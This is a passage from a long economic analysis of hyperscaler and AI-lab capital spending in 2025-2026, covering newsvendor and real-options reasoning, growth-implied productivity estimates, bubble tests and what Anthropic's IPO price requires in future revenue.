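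In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, argued that spending too little on AI was a larger risk than spending too much (Lazarus, 2025, *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). He thought an AI collapse was "definitely a possibility" and that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate. But if superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) is possible in three years, he argued, a company that has built on a five-year timeline will be poorly positioned for the most important technology in history.

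Alphabet was still making the argument in October 2026, when its president, Ruth Porat, told a conference that a company must invest for long-term growth because "by the time you need it, it's too late". Meta's emphasis has changed. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A year later he said in Meta's results statement that "our investments are paying off", as Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

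In 2024 and 2025 the executives said that they could live with a surplus, but in 2026 they mostly say that there is none. Porat relied on this newer claim when an interviewer asked her about Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who expects the boom to end in "massive capital destruction" as cheaper Chinese models take market share. *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* (Lake, 2026) quotes her reply that it is "illogical" to say that demand exceeds Alphabet's capacity and yet Alphabet cannot earn a return. Google Cloud's operating profit had more than tripled to $8.8 billion in the second quarter, which supports her on current business. It doesn't refute Wood's forecast, which is about the prices that today's chips will earn in later years.

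The older claim is the more interesting one, because it would justify building even without a shortage. It has four premises:

- New capacity takes a year or more to arrive, so a company that waits for demand to appear cannot serve it in time.
- Ground that a rival gains in the meantime is hard to win back.
- If AI customers don't need all the capacity, the company can use the rest elsewhere or rent it out.
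- The company is rich enough to survive having built too much.

### How much to build when demand is uncertain

The newsvendor problem is a standard model in operations research for this kind of decision. A newspaper seller must order copies before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses money on unsold copies after ordering too many and misses sales after ordering too few. A company ordering data centers for 2028 faces the same choice.

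Suppose the company considers adding one more unit of capacity. If demand turns out to exceed what it has already planned, the extra unit saves it the cost of a shortage, $c_s$. If demand fits within the existing plan, the extra unit stands idle and costs $c_i$. The company should keep adding units until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when

$$P(\text{demand} \le \text{capacity}) = \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_i}$$

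If a missing unit costs three times as much as an idle one, the right side is 3/4, and the company should build to the 75th percentile of its demand forecast. Suppose it forecasts that demand for data centers is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 12 gigawatts, and that an idle gigawatt costs $10 billion a year and a missing one $30 billion. Building 8 gigawatts, the average forecast, leads to expected losses of $40 billion a year from idle and missing capacity. Building 10, the 75th percentile, reduces them to $30 billion. Although 10 is the right amount to build, the company will have idle capacity three times out of four, and on average more than a fifth of its data centers will have no customers.

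How far the rule justifies the current spending depends on the costs of an idle gigawatt and a missing one, which nobody outside the companies knows. The bank estimates in the previous section allow a rough calculation. Goldman Sachs estimates that a gigawatt must bring in $11.6 billion of revenue a year to return 15%. About $0.8 billion of that covers running costs, which a company saves if the gigawatt is idle, so an idle gigawatt costs about $10.8 billion a year. A missing gigawatt costs the revenue it would have earned above $11.6 billion. At the rental price that Morgan Stanley assumes, $22.9 billion a year, that is about $11.3 billion, so the company should build to about the 51st percentile. At the $30.4 billion that Morgan Stanley assumes for selling access to models, it should build to the 64th at most, since selling models also involves costs that Goldman's figure leaves out.

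On these numbers the two risks are similar in size, and under-investing is not "dramatically" worse. Building to the 75th percentile would be justified only if a gigawatt earned about $44 billion a year, nearly twice Morgan Stanley's rental price, or if each missing gigawatt did about $21 billion a year of harm beyond the lost rent, for example by sending customers permanently to a rival. If prices fell to Goldman's $11.6 billion, the company would lose nothing by being a gigawatt short and should build only what it is sure to sell. The executives' claim therefore depends mostly on lasting damage from being late and on other uses for a surplus.

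The rule also implies a limit on spending. Each added gigawatt is more likely to stand idle than the one before, so spending too little may no longer be the larger risk at $51 billion a quarter, even though it was at $13 billion. The executives have not published the demand forecasts or costs that would show where they think the limit is. In April 2026 an analyst asked Zuckerberg what signs would show that Meta was on a healthy path to a return. *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he called this "a very technical question" and said that Meta watches whether it is on track to build leading models and products. Those are signs of technical progress, and Meta could meet them while losing money.

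Without a stopping point, the argument would justify more spending in any boom. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, objects that the same logic drove Bernie Ebbers, who ran the telecom company WorldCom, in the 1990s. The objection shows that the reasoning is unsafe when the demand forecast is wrong, as the telecom builders' was, but not that today's forecasts are wrong.

### Construction times and lost ground

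The premise about construction times is the best supported. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center. According to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*, an analyst asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in February 2026 what kept him up at night, and he named compute capacity and limits on power, land and supply chains. He expected Alphabet to be short of capacity all year even though it planned to double its capex.

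Land, power and buildings take longest to arrange, but servers are the larger expense and wear out sooner. About 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure at the time went to servers, and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. In the $100 billion example of the previous section, the yearly charge was $15.8 billion for the chips and $4.7 billion for the buildings and power equipment, so a company that prepared the site but put off buying chips would bear less than a quarter of the full yearly charge. Long construction times are therefore a good reason to secure sites and power early, but a much weaker reason to buy chips before customers appear, unless the chips themselves have long waiting lists.

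In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that the company wants as much capacity as it can get in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and beyond, it is laying "data center and network foundations" but will wait to decide on servers until it can see what it needs. Li considers near-term capacity more valuable than long-term capacity. This suggests that Meta's managers are less sure of the case for over-building the further ahead they look.

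Whether a company can win back lost ground is harder to judge. Zuckerberg expects the company that is best at a given capability to collect a large part of its value, which would make second place worth much less than first. But the cloud business suggests that a company in third place can gain a lot of ground in two years. In mid-2024, Google Cloud had revenue of $10.3 billion a quarter and was well behind Amazon and Microsoft. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that its quarterly revenue had reached $31 billion by the third quarter of 2026. In the first quarter of that year, it had grown 63% from a year earlier, compared with 28% at Amazon's larger AWS.

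Supporters of heavy spending can also cite this history. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, named AI products and the Gemini 3 model among the largest reasons for the cloud growth. If she is right, Google gained because it had invested in AI, and a competitor that had held back would probably have lost customers. Easy switching helps a company recover a lost lead, but it also makes a lead harder to keep.

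Meta's own record is similarly mixed. It set up a new AI organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in 2025, and released its first frontier model in October 2026. Meta had fallen behind and caught up in well under two years, but only because it could buy enormous amounts of computing power and hire expensive researchers. Li also conceded to analysts that Meta's 3.6 billion users would let it offer valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". If Meta can profit without a leading model, then by being late it would lose some new markets but not its business.

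The evidence suggests that a company with billions of users or a large cloud business would lose money and time by spending too little, but would not be shut out permanently. The exception is the case Zuckerberg cares about most, in which superintelligence arrives suddenly and whoever has the most compute gains a lead that no one can close. No past technology provides a test of this case. Much of the extra cost of a shortage depends on it, so his argument will persuade mainly readers who give it a substantial probability.

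### What surplus capacity is worth

A company loses less on surplus capacity if it can put that capacity to other uses. Suppose being a gigawatt short and having a gigawatt idle would each cost the company $10 billion a year, so that it should build to the median of its demand forecast. If other work can recover two-thirds of the cost of the idle gigawatt, that cost falls to $3.3 billion, and the company should build to the 75th percentile. Valuable enough alternative uses can therefore justify heavy building even if no rival threatens the company.

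Zuckerberg gave the fullest account of Meta's fallbacks in the *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). If superintelligence takes longer than the optimists expect, he said, Meta will use the extra compute to improve recommendations and advertising on Facebook and Instagram. If it still has too much, it can sell access to its models or rent out the machines. In the "very worst case", it will have "prebuilt for a couple of years", and will slow construction and accept some loss and depreciation until its needs catch up with its capacity.

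The advertising fallback is the strongest of these because its value depends on advertisers rather than on demand for AI products. Li reported in July 2026 that improved models for understanding users and ranking ads had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. Meta's advertising revenue grew 27% that quarter. Zuckerberg also says that Meta has repeatedly built capacity based on what it considered an aggressive assumption, then found profitable uses for more. But Meta does not disclose how much profit it earns from an extra unit of compute, and it presumably fills the most profitable uses first. Although its advertising system was short of chips in 2025, it may not earn the same return on two or three times as many.

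Renting out the surplus looks attractive today. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was getting many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". The offers show that the machines have an outside market, but Meta received them during a shortage. Meta would most want to rent out its surplus if AI demand disappointed, but other companies would then have spare machines too, so the surplus would be worth least. The same applies to a cloud company that counts on shifting capacity from one AI customer to another.

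If the data centers in the $100 billion example earned nothing for two years, the company would still owe the yearly charge of $20.5 billion, and those two payments are worth about $36 billion today. For Meta's 2026 capex of about $140 billion, the loss would be roughly $50 billion. This is a severe case, since some of the capacity would surely be used. But calling the capacity "prebuilt" assumes that demand eventually arrives. If AI customers never need it, or newer chips make it uncompetitive before they do, the loss will be larger.

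Meta would survive such losses, though its shareholders would be furious. Its operating income in the third quarter of 2026, excluding a $10 billion legal settlement, was $22.9 billion. At that rate, misspending $200 billion would cost a little over two years of operating income. That doesn't justify misspending the money, but Meta's ability to survive the loss makes the newsvendor rule appropriate, because the rule weighs only average losses. A company that could not survive a large loss needs a different rule.

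### The value of waiting

The newsvendor must order now or never, but a company can often build part of its capacity today and decide on the rest next year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the standard economics text on the subject, treats the chance to invest later as an asset. If an investment is hard to reverse and the future is uncertain, a company that waits can learn more and avoid the bad outcomes. Investing today gives up that chance, so the investment's net present value must be at least as large as the value of waiting, not just positive.

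Take the earlier example of a $100 data center worth $200 if demand is strong, a 40% chance, and $50 if it is weak. Building now yields an expected gain of $10. Suppose instead that the company waits a year, finds out which kind of demand it faces, and builds only if demand is strong. It then gains $100 with a probability of 40%. Discounted for a year at 10%, that is worth

$$\frac{0.4 \times (200-100)}{1.1} \approx \$36$$

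Waiting is worth more than three times as much as building now, even though building now passes the ordinary test of a sound investment. This is a serious argument for critics of the spending, because AI companies learn a great deal in a year. Almost no one could have known at the start of 2026 that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic would rise three and a half times in eight months of that year.

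The example assumes that the opportunity will still be there if the company waits. A rival that builds first may sign long contracts with the best customers or take the available power. If strong demand then arrives, the late company's data center may be worth much less than $200. If a late start cuts that value by a little over a third, to below about $127, waiting is worth less than the $10 from building immediately. Damage to the existing business would also reduce the value of waiting, for example if being late cost Alphabet some of its search revenue. Dixit and Pindyck note that in an industry with few firms, the fear that a competitor will move first can push a company to invest early.

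How much of the value of waiting to invest disappears depends on how hard it is to regain lost ground, and the evidence on that is mixed. Fear of falling behind can also reduce that value by itself. Each company is reacting partly to the others' spending, and together they may build more capacity than any of them wanted.

Companies have options between full construction and doing nothing. Li said in 2025 that Meta was preparing sites in stages and forming partnerships to give itself "option value" for later needs. A site with power but no servers keeps that option open inexpensively and protects the company against a rival's head start. Alphabet has less room to wait than its yearly budget suggests. Its purchase and lease commitments total $1.08 trillion and run past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). A company that has already committed the money has given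 up some of its ability to wait, even if it has not yet received the equipment.

### Why the labs have to be more careful

Amodei expects AI to become very powerful within a few years and finds it hard to see how revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. Even so, he argued for restraint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, citing timing as his reason.

According to The Decoder's summary of Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Compute has to be reserved one or two years ahead, so planning for that growth would mean committing in advance to spend $1 trillion a year, probably for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, there would be "no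 hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Revenue at the end of 2027 would be about $250 billion if growth were fivefold, and $100 billion if tenfold growth came a year late. He therefore buys for "hundreds of billions, not trillions", and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn away customers.

A healthy profit margin gives a lab only limited protection if it overestimates its growth. Amodei gave a simplified example of a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. Its compute bill is fixed, so it breaks even if revenue is a third below forecast. If the lab planned for tenfold growth in a year and grew only fivefold, revenue would be half the forecast. The lab would then lose money and have to ask investors for more just after missing its target.

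Patel objected that more compute is worth a lot if a competitor is buying a trillion dollars' worth, which is Zuckerberg's argument applied to labs. Amodei conceded some gain, but replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. Patel also asked whether a lab that predicts profits is under-investing. Amodei said no, but his explanation partly supports the suggestion, because he said a lab makes a profit when demand is higher than it expected and a loss when demand is lower. He called this a "hellish demand prediction problem".

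So far Anthropic's growth has exceeded his planning example. Tenfold growth over the year would have taken its run rate from $10 billion to about $38 billion by the end of July 2026, and the reported figure was $65 billion. During those months, the company was more likely to have too little compute than too much. That doesn't make the caution a mistake, since the company could not have known how fast it would grow, and its growth did slow in the third quarter.

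Zuckerberg and Amodei are both uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive. Zuckerberg builds for the early date and Amodei avoids betting on it, because being wrong would have different consequences for them. In the newsvendor example, the company that expected demand of 4 to 12 gigawatts should build 10 if it can absorb any loss. Suppose a lab with the same forecast and costs per gigawatt would go bankrupt if more than 3 gigawatts stood idle. If it built 10, it would fail whenever demand came in below 7, a 37.5% chance. To keep the chance of failure to 10%, it could build only 7.8 gigawatts, slightly less than its average forecast.

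A hyperscaler also has better uses for surplus computing capacity. Meta can use spare chips to sell more advertising, which helps cover their cost. A lab puts its surplus into research, as Amodei describes it, so it gets stronger models but no extra cash to pay its bills. Zuckerberg also contrasted Meta with the labs in September 2025, saying that Meta's survival did not depend on AI. He called it an "open question" how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money, which he said depended partly on economic conditions beyond their control.

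The hyperscalers' advantage has shrunk as they have spent more. Meta's cash and securities exceeded its debt by $15.6 billion in September 2025 and by $6.6 billion in June 2026. Its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the first time in the second quarter of 2026 and reached minus $9.1 billion in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's capex equaled 121% of its operating cash flow, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

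Alphabet made $26.2 billion in profit that quarter and is nowhere near the bankruptcy that worries Amodei. But its $1.08 trillion of commitments equals more than six years of operating cash flow at the third quarter's pace. Pichai's argument was easier to accept in 2024, when Alphabet could have paid the full cost of overinvesting out of its leftover cash.

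## The case that the spending is a sound bet on economic growth

The executives defend their own companies' spending by comparing two possible losses, while some economists make a broader case by inferring future growth from the spending itself. Companies should invest only what they expect to earn back, so if capex rises fivefold in four years, their managers must expect AI to become much more productive. A gain that large would raise economic growth. Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School and an investor at Point72, calculated how large the expected gain must be.

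### How much productivity the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter's model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output $Y$ depends on its capital $K$, such as chips and data centers, and on its productivity $z$, which covers everything that makes the capital more useful, such as better models:

$$Y = z^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. If productivity stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%. Wachter and Wachter's investment rule from the first section, under which the last dollar returns the cost of capital $r$ plus depreciation $\delta$, becomes

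$$\alpha\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha} = r + \delta$$

As long as the right side stays the same, so does the ratio of $z$ to $K$. If productivity doubles, the best amount of capital also doubles. An outsider who knows how much capital the companies want can therefore work out how much they think productivity has grown. The outsider doesn't need to know the cost of capital, provided it hasn't changed.

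The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so that $155 billion a year would just maintain a stock worth $620 billion. They put the companies' capex from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. If productivity has risen by a factor $G$, that money has to cover three things:

- $155 billion replaces one year's depreciation of the old stock.
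- $620 billion × ($G$ − 1) raises the stock to its new level.
- $620 billion × 0.75$G$ replaces three years' depreciation of the larger stock.

Setting the sum equal to $2,452 billion gives

$$G = \frac{2452/620 + 0.75}{1.75} \approx 2.7$$

The companies' capital stock therefore grows by about $1.05 trillion, to $1.67 trillion. The investment loses money in present value unless AI capital has become about 2.7 times as productive.

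The factor of 2.7 is sensitive to its inputs. It falls to 2.2 if depreciation is 15% a year, a rate that allows for long-lived buildings. About 44% of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, and the factor would be 2.4 if capex stayed at its 2026 level. The 2022 baseline also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If $100 billion a year of the spending were unrelated to AI, the factor would rise to 5.8, but it would apply to a sector about a third as large. The AI sector would still add $1.05 trillion of capital, so the effect on the economy would be the same.

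### From productivity to growth

In the model, the AI sector makes up about 3% of American output before the boom. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, a 2.7-fold increase raises that share to 8% and adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8% a year. They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI share of output | Yearly AI capex afterwards |
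|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Only the low end of this range comes from the capex figures. The rest depends on the 50% probabilities. The authors chose 50% because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, and they support the choice with forecasts of when AI will match people, which differ by decades.

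The last column is less encouraging for the companies than the growth figures. In the moderate scenario the economy gains, but capex settles more than 40% below the paper's 2026 forecast of $755 billion. Bain's industry-wide projection of $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 makes sense in this model only if at least one more jump arrives. So the companies could be right about today's AI and still be building too much for 2030.

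The 5% figure also depends on the assumption that the investments pay off. In the model, each dollar of capital must earn 40 cents a year, 15 cents to cover the 15% cost of capital and 25 cents to cover depreciation. Capital earns a third of the sector's output, so each dollar of capital requires $1.20 of output a year. For $1.05 trillion of extra capital, that is $1.26 trillion a year, or about 5% of the model's economy. This is another form of the required-revenue calculation, but Bernstein and Cummings ask whether the revenue will arrive, while Wachter and Wachter assume that it will and calculate how much larger the economy must then be.

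A one-third capital share is standard for a whole economy, but data centers employ few people, so capital probably earns more of their output. If the share were two-thirds, the same equipment would need to generate only about $630 billion of extra output, and the gain in GDP would be about half as large. Either output requirement is far above Exponential View's run rate of $175 billion for the sector, even allowing for returns that appear in other businesses.

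### Why other estimates are lower

The usual starting point for a low estimate is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He builds his estimate from the tasks that people do at work. He reckons that AI could affect about 20% of American work, measured by wages, and that within ten years companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. He expects the cost of those tasks to fall by 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives the gain in productivity:

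$$4.6\% \times 14.4\% \approx 0.7\%$$

Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by a total of 0.9–1.6% over ten years, allowing for the extra investment that AI would attract. Wachter and Wachter describe their moderate scenario as an order of magnitude above such estimates, but they are comparing their GDP figure with his productivity figure. Their GDP figure is about three and a half to six times his.

Much of the gap comes from the inputs rather than the method. *AI and Growth* (2024), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, applied the same formula to other published evidence. Its median estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. If companies used AI for all the work Acemoglu considers exposed to it and cut the cost of that work by 27%, his formula would give 5.4%, the same as the moderate scenario's GDP figure. He took his cost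 savings from early studies of AI assistants for writing and customer support. Since the end of 2023, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic has risen fiftyfold, so customers have found many more tasks worth paying for. His estimate now looks too low, but nobody can yet tell by how much.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a newer survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. The moderate scenario needs 0.8% of extra output every year, so AI's customers expect about a third of the growth that its developers must be counting on. Customers can underestimate a new technology, and a survey of existing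 companies misses start-ups, but these customers' purchases have to pay for the data centers.

Official statistics do not yet settle the disagreement. Wachter and Wachter concede that the boom appears in investment data but not in productivity data. AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP in the year to the end of 2025. Most of that contribution came from construction and equipment purchases, which raise GDP when they happen, even if nobody uses the data centers later. People sometimes mistake it for the payoff from the investment.

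Many economists expect AI's productivity gains to be delayed, because reorganizing work costs money and can lower measured productivity before it rises, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. Wang and Chen (2026) suggest in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that investors may be paying for the later gains before the economy has gone through the early costs. Weak productivity data in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that AI has failed, though a long delay would still hurt the companies investing in it.

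### Whether the companies are right

The calculation assumes that the managers have good judgment. Wachter and Wachter give two ways the spending could exceed the true gain. Managers may share excessive optimism, as the builders of fiber-optic networks did in the late 1990s. They may also be competing for the same customers, with each company investing as if it will win a market share that they cannot all have.

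To examine racing, the paper repeats the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Amazon must then expect its AI productivity to double. The required multiple is 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Even companies that ignore their rivals must therefore expect large gains. But five companies can each expect to dominate a market that has room for two, in which case the losers' equipment adds much less to growth than the model assumes.

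Another problem is that executives would rather build too much than too little, so their spending can overstate the demand they expect. The company in the newsvendor example should build 10 gigawatts although its forecasts average 8, so an outsider who treated the 10 as its forecast would overestimate expected demand by 25%. The factor of 2.7 could be too high for the same reason. Higher prices can also inflate it. Meta attributed part of its higher capex forecast for 2026 to more expensive components, which raise spending without adding machines.

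Other errors would make the factor too low. Cautious managers may invest less than would be profitable, and a company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. The calculation also leaves out xAI and the neoclouds, whose spending would raise the factor.

Managers see orders and usage that outsiders cannot, so their willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars is evidence that the spending is sound. Anyone who accepts Acemoglu's figure has to explain why five experienced companies are making what Wachter and Wachter say would be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". But the companies hear the same forecasts and watch each other's announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be.

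### What share prices add

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate how much growth investors expect after 2030. In May 2026, yearly dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06% of its price. If investors want a return of about 8% a year after inflation, dividends must grow by about 7% a year. In the model, that growth comes from further AI jumps, each with a 4% chance of arriving in any year.

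This estimate probably overstates the growth investors expect, because American companies also return a great deal of cash by buying back their shares. It also assumes that share prices are right. If investors are optimistic because the hyperscalers are spending so much, and managers spend more because their shares are rising, then the investors' and managers' judgments are not independent.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, shows how such a loop could be rational. Caballero, an economist at MIT, starts from the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its equipment, which economists call Tobin's q. When q is high, the market values a new data center at more than it costs to build, so companies build. The boom then develops in steps:

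1. Investors become optimistic, share prices jump, and investment rises.
2. Companies use the new AI capital for work that people used to do. Returns on capital normally fall as it accumulates, but AI also adds to the supply of labor, which keeps returns level for a long stretch.
3. Income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it.
4. The extra saving eventually pushes interest rates down, which makes future profits worth more today. That justifies the high prices with which the boom began.

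The economy comes to rest when the return on capital, $r_K$, equals what its owners must earn. With $R$ for the interest rate, $\delta$ for depreciation and $\bar{q}$ for the long-run value of q, the condition is

$$r_K(K) = \left[R(K) + \delta\right]\bar{q}$$

Both sides fall as capital $K$ grows, except that the left side stays constant while AI is taking over tasks. With the same technology, the two sides can therefore be equal at both a low level of capital and a much higher one. If investors stay confident, the economy moves to the high level. If they lose confidence partway, prices fall, investment collapses and the economy returns to the low level, so the pessimists also turn out to be right.

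Future earnings can justify high prices on the way up, so these prices are not a bubble in the usual sense. But they last only while enough people expect them to. This complicates the argument from capex, because a company's spending may come as much from its confidence that others will keep investing as from its knowledge of what AI can do.

In Caballero's model, high investment becomes the only outcome if AI is productive enough, but it is no longer possible if AI disappoints. Government borrowing, faster obsolescence or more cautious lenders can also rule it out, because they raise the return that AI capital must earn.

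Even a successful boom would benefit people unevenly. Wages would stagnate while AI took over tasks, and workers would end up with a permanently smaller share of income. The spending could therefore be a sound bet for shareholders even if many workers came to regret it.

Caballero calls the paper "a possibility argument" and does not claim that today's prices fit the model. Current interest rates cannot test the model, because it predicts that rates stay high early in the boom and fall sharply only later. High rates in 2026 are therefore consistent with both a boom that will succeed and one that will fail.

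### Looking for a bubble layer by layer

If prices can be high for good or bad reasons, a test should separate the two. Wang and Chen review the available methods and propose combining them:

- **Comparing price with value.** An analyst estimates what an asset's future cash is worth and measures how far the price exceeds it. The result depends heavily on assumed growth and profit margins, so a large gap may mean only that the estimate is too low.
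- **Testing for explosive growth.** A statistical test checks whether a price rises faster the higher it gets, which ordinary price movements do not do. This can date the start of a boom, but earnings can also grow explosively, as the AI labs' revenue has.
- **Fitting a crash pattern.** Some researchers look for faster-than-exponential growth with ever quicker swings, which they think precedes crashes. The results change easily with the dates that the analyst chooses.
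- **Measuring hype.** News coverage, share sales and search traffic become warning signs when they grow faster than revenue.
- **Checking the payback.** This is the required-revenue calculation.

Wang and Chen do not run the combined test. They apply its logic to published evidence and judge each layer of the industry separately.

| Layer | What supports prices | What could make them too high |
|---|---|---|
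| Chips | Large sales and high margins | Few customers, who may order twice during shortages |
| Cloud companies | Existing customers and strong finances | Low returns on spending to defend market share |
| Data centers and power | Scarce electricity and sites | Long-term financing of equipment that dates quickly |
| Model developers | Fast revenue growth | High computing costs and cheaper rivals |
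| Applications and agents | Automation of real work | Customers who can easily switch |

They see the most bubble-like signs among highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. They find better support for the leading chip and cloud companies, which already earn large profits. Overall, they describe AI as "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it remains a hypothesis for the test they propose.

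Greenwood and colleagues (2019) found that after an industry's share prices rise sharply, a crash becomes more likely, but average returns are not necessarily lower. By that evidence, AI shares could be fairly priced on average and still be unusually risky to own.

### What Anthropic's price requires

Anthropic, one of those highly valued model developers, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which brought the company $91.6 billion and its selling shareholders about $2 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of stock at the same price. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, the first day of trading, and closed at $97.17.

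Reports of Anthropic's value differ because they count different shares. About 13.37 billion shares were outstanding after the sale, which gives a value of $1.30 trillion at the closing price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the value at roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter based on the final prospectus, counted 18.14 billion shares, including employees' stock and options and the notes that Amazon can convert into shares. The larger count is better suited to a question about future profits, because those holders will have a claim on them too. It gives a value of $1.76 trillion, about 26 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

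Suppose an investor wants 10% a year and that Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no further shares for ten years. By 2036 the company must be worth

$$\$1.76\text{ trillion} \times 1.1^{10} \approx \$4.6\text{ trillion}$$

If the market then values Anthropic at 25 times its yearly profit, the company would need to earn about $183 billion a year after tax. Alphabet earns about $105 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. The revenue Anthropic would need depends on its profit margin.

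| Profit after tax, as a share of revenue | Revenue needed in 2036 at a 10% return | Revenue needed in 2036 at a 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $914 billion | $1,426 billion |
| 30% | $609 billion | $951 billion |
| 40% | $457 billion | $713 billion |

In Amodei's example, a healthy lab makes a profit of $50 billion on revenue of $150 billion, a margin of about 26% after a 21% tax. At that margin and a 10% return, Anthropic needs to grow its revenue by 26% a year for ten years, to roughly $700 billion. On the smaller share count, it would need about $510 billion.

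Growth of 26% a year would be a steep slowdown for Anthropic. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over those nine months is a poor measure of the business, because most of it comes from convertible notes. The notes rise in value with the company's shares, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss.

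The amount of revenue is more demanding than the growth rate. If Anthropic had revenue of $700 billion, that would be more than half of the $1.26 trillion in extra output that the whole AI sector needs in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, leaving the rest for OpenAI, Google, Meta and everyone else. In the transformative scenario, the sector's extra output is nearly $5 trillion, and Anthropic would need about a seventh of it. Unless buyers expect Anthropic to dominate the industry, its price makes sense only if they expect at least one more large jump in AI's productivity.

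The first-day price is a rough measure of what investors believe. The offering covered only about 8% of outstanding shares, so a small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price. Wang and Chen note that this is more likely when pessimists have trouble betting against a stock. Between the opening and the close, Anthropic's value fell by about $260 billion, more than twice what it had just raised from the public and its suppliers.

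The return on investing in Anthropic also depends heavily on its revenue in 2027. In the October issue of *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimated the return for investors who buy at a valuation of $2 trillion, near the company's opening value. It assumed that after 2027 Anthropic's revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years. If 2027 revenue is about $82 billion, which would continue the third quarter's slowdown, buyers earn 2.2–4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. If it is about $193 billion, which would match the slowest of the eight growth rates the newsletter measured, they earn 11.4–13.9%. At the closing value of $1.76 trillion, each return would be about 1.3 percentage points higher.

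## Whether demand is real and growing fast enough

Anthropic's share price and most of the capex of 2026 and 2027 depend on future revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest buyers of the capacity that this capex pays for, so their accounts are a good place to check how much of the demand is funded by customers and how much by investors.

### What the two labs earn and lose

Anthropic filed a prospectus with American regulators on October 26, 2026, and added its third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from reporters who spoke to its investors or saw documents sent to them. The table takes Anthropic's figures from reports of its filing in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) and the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. The OpenAI figures are those collected in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn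 a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. A few entries for the first and second quarters were calculated by subtraction or from reported growth rates.

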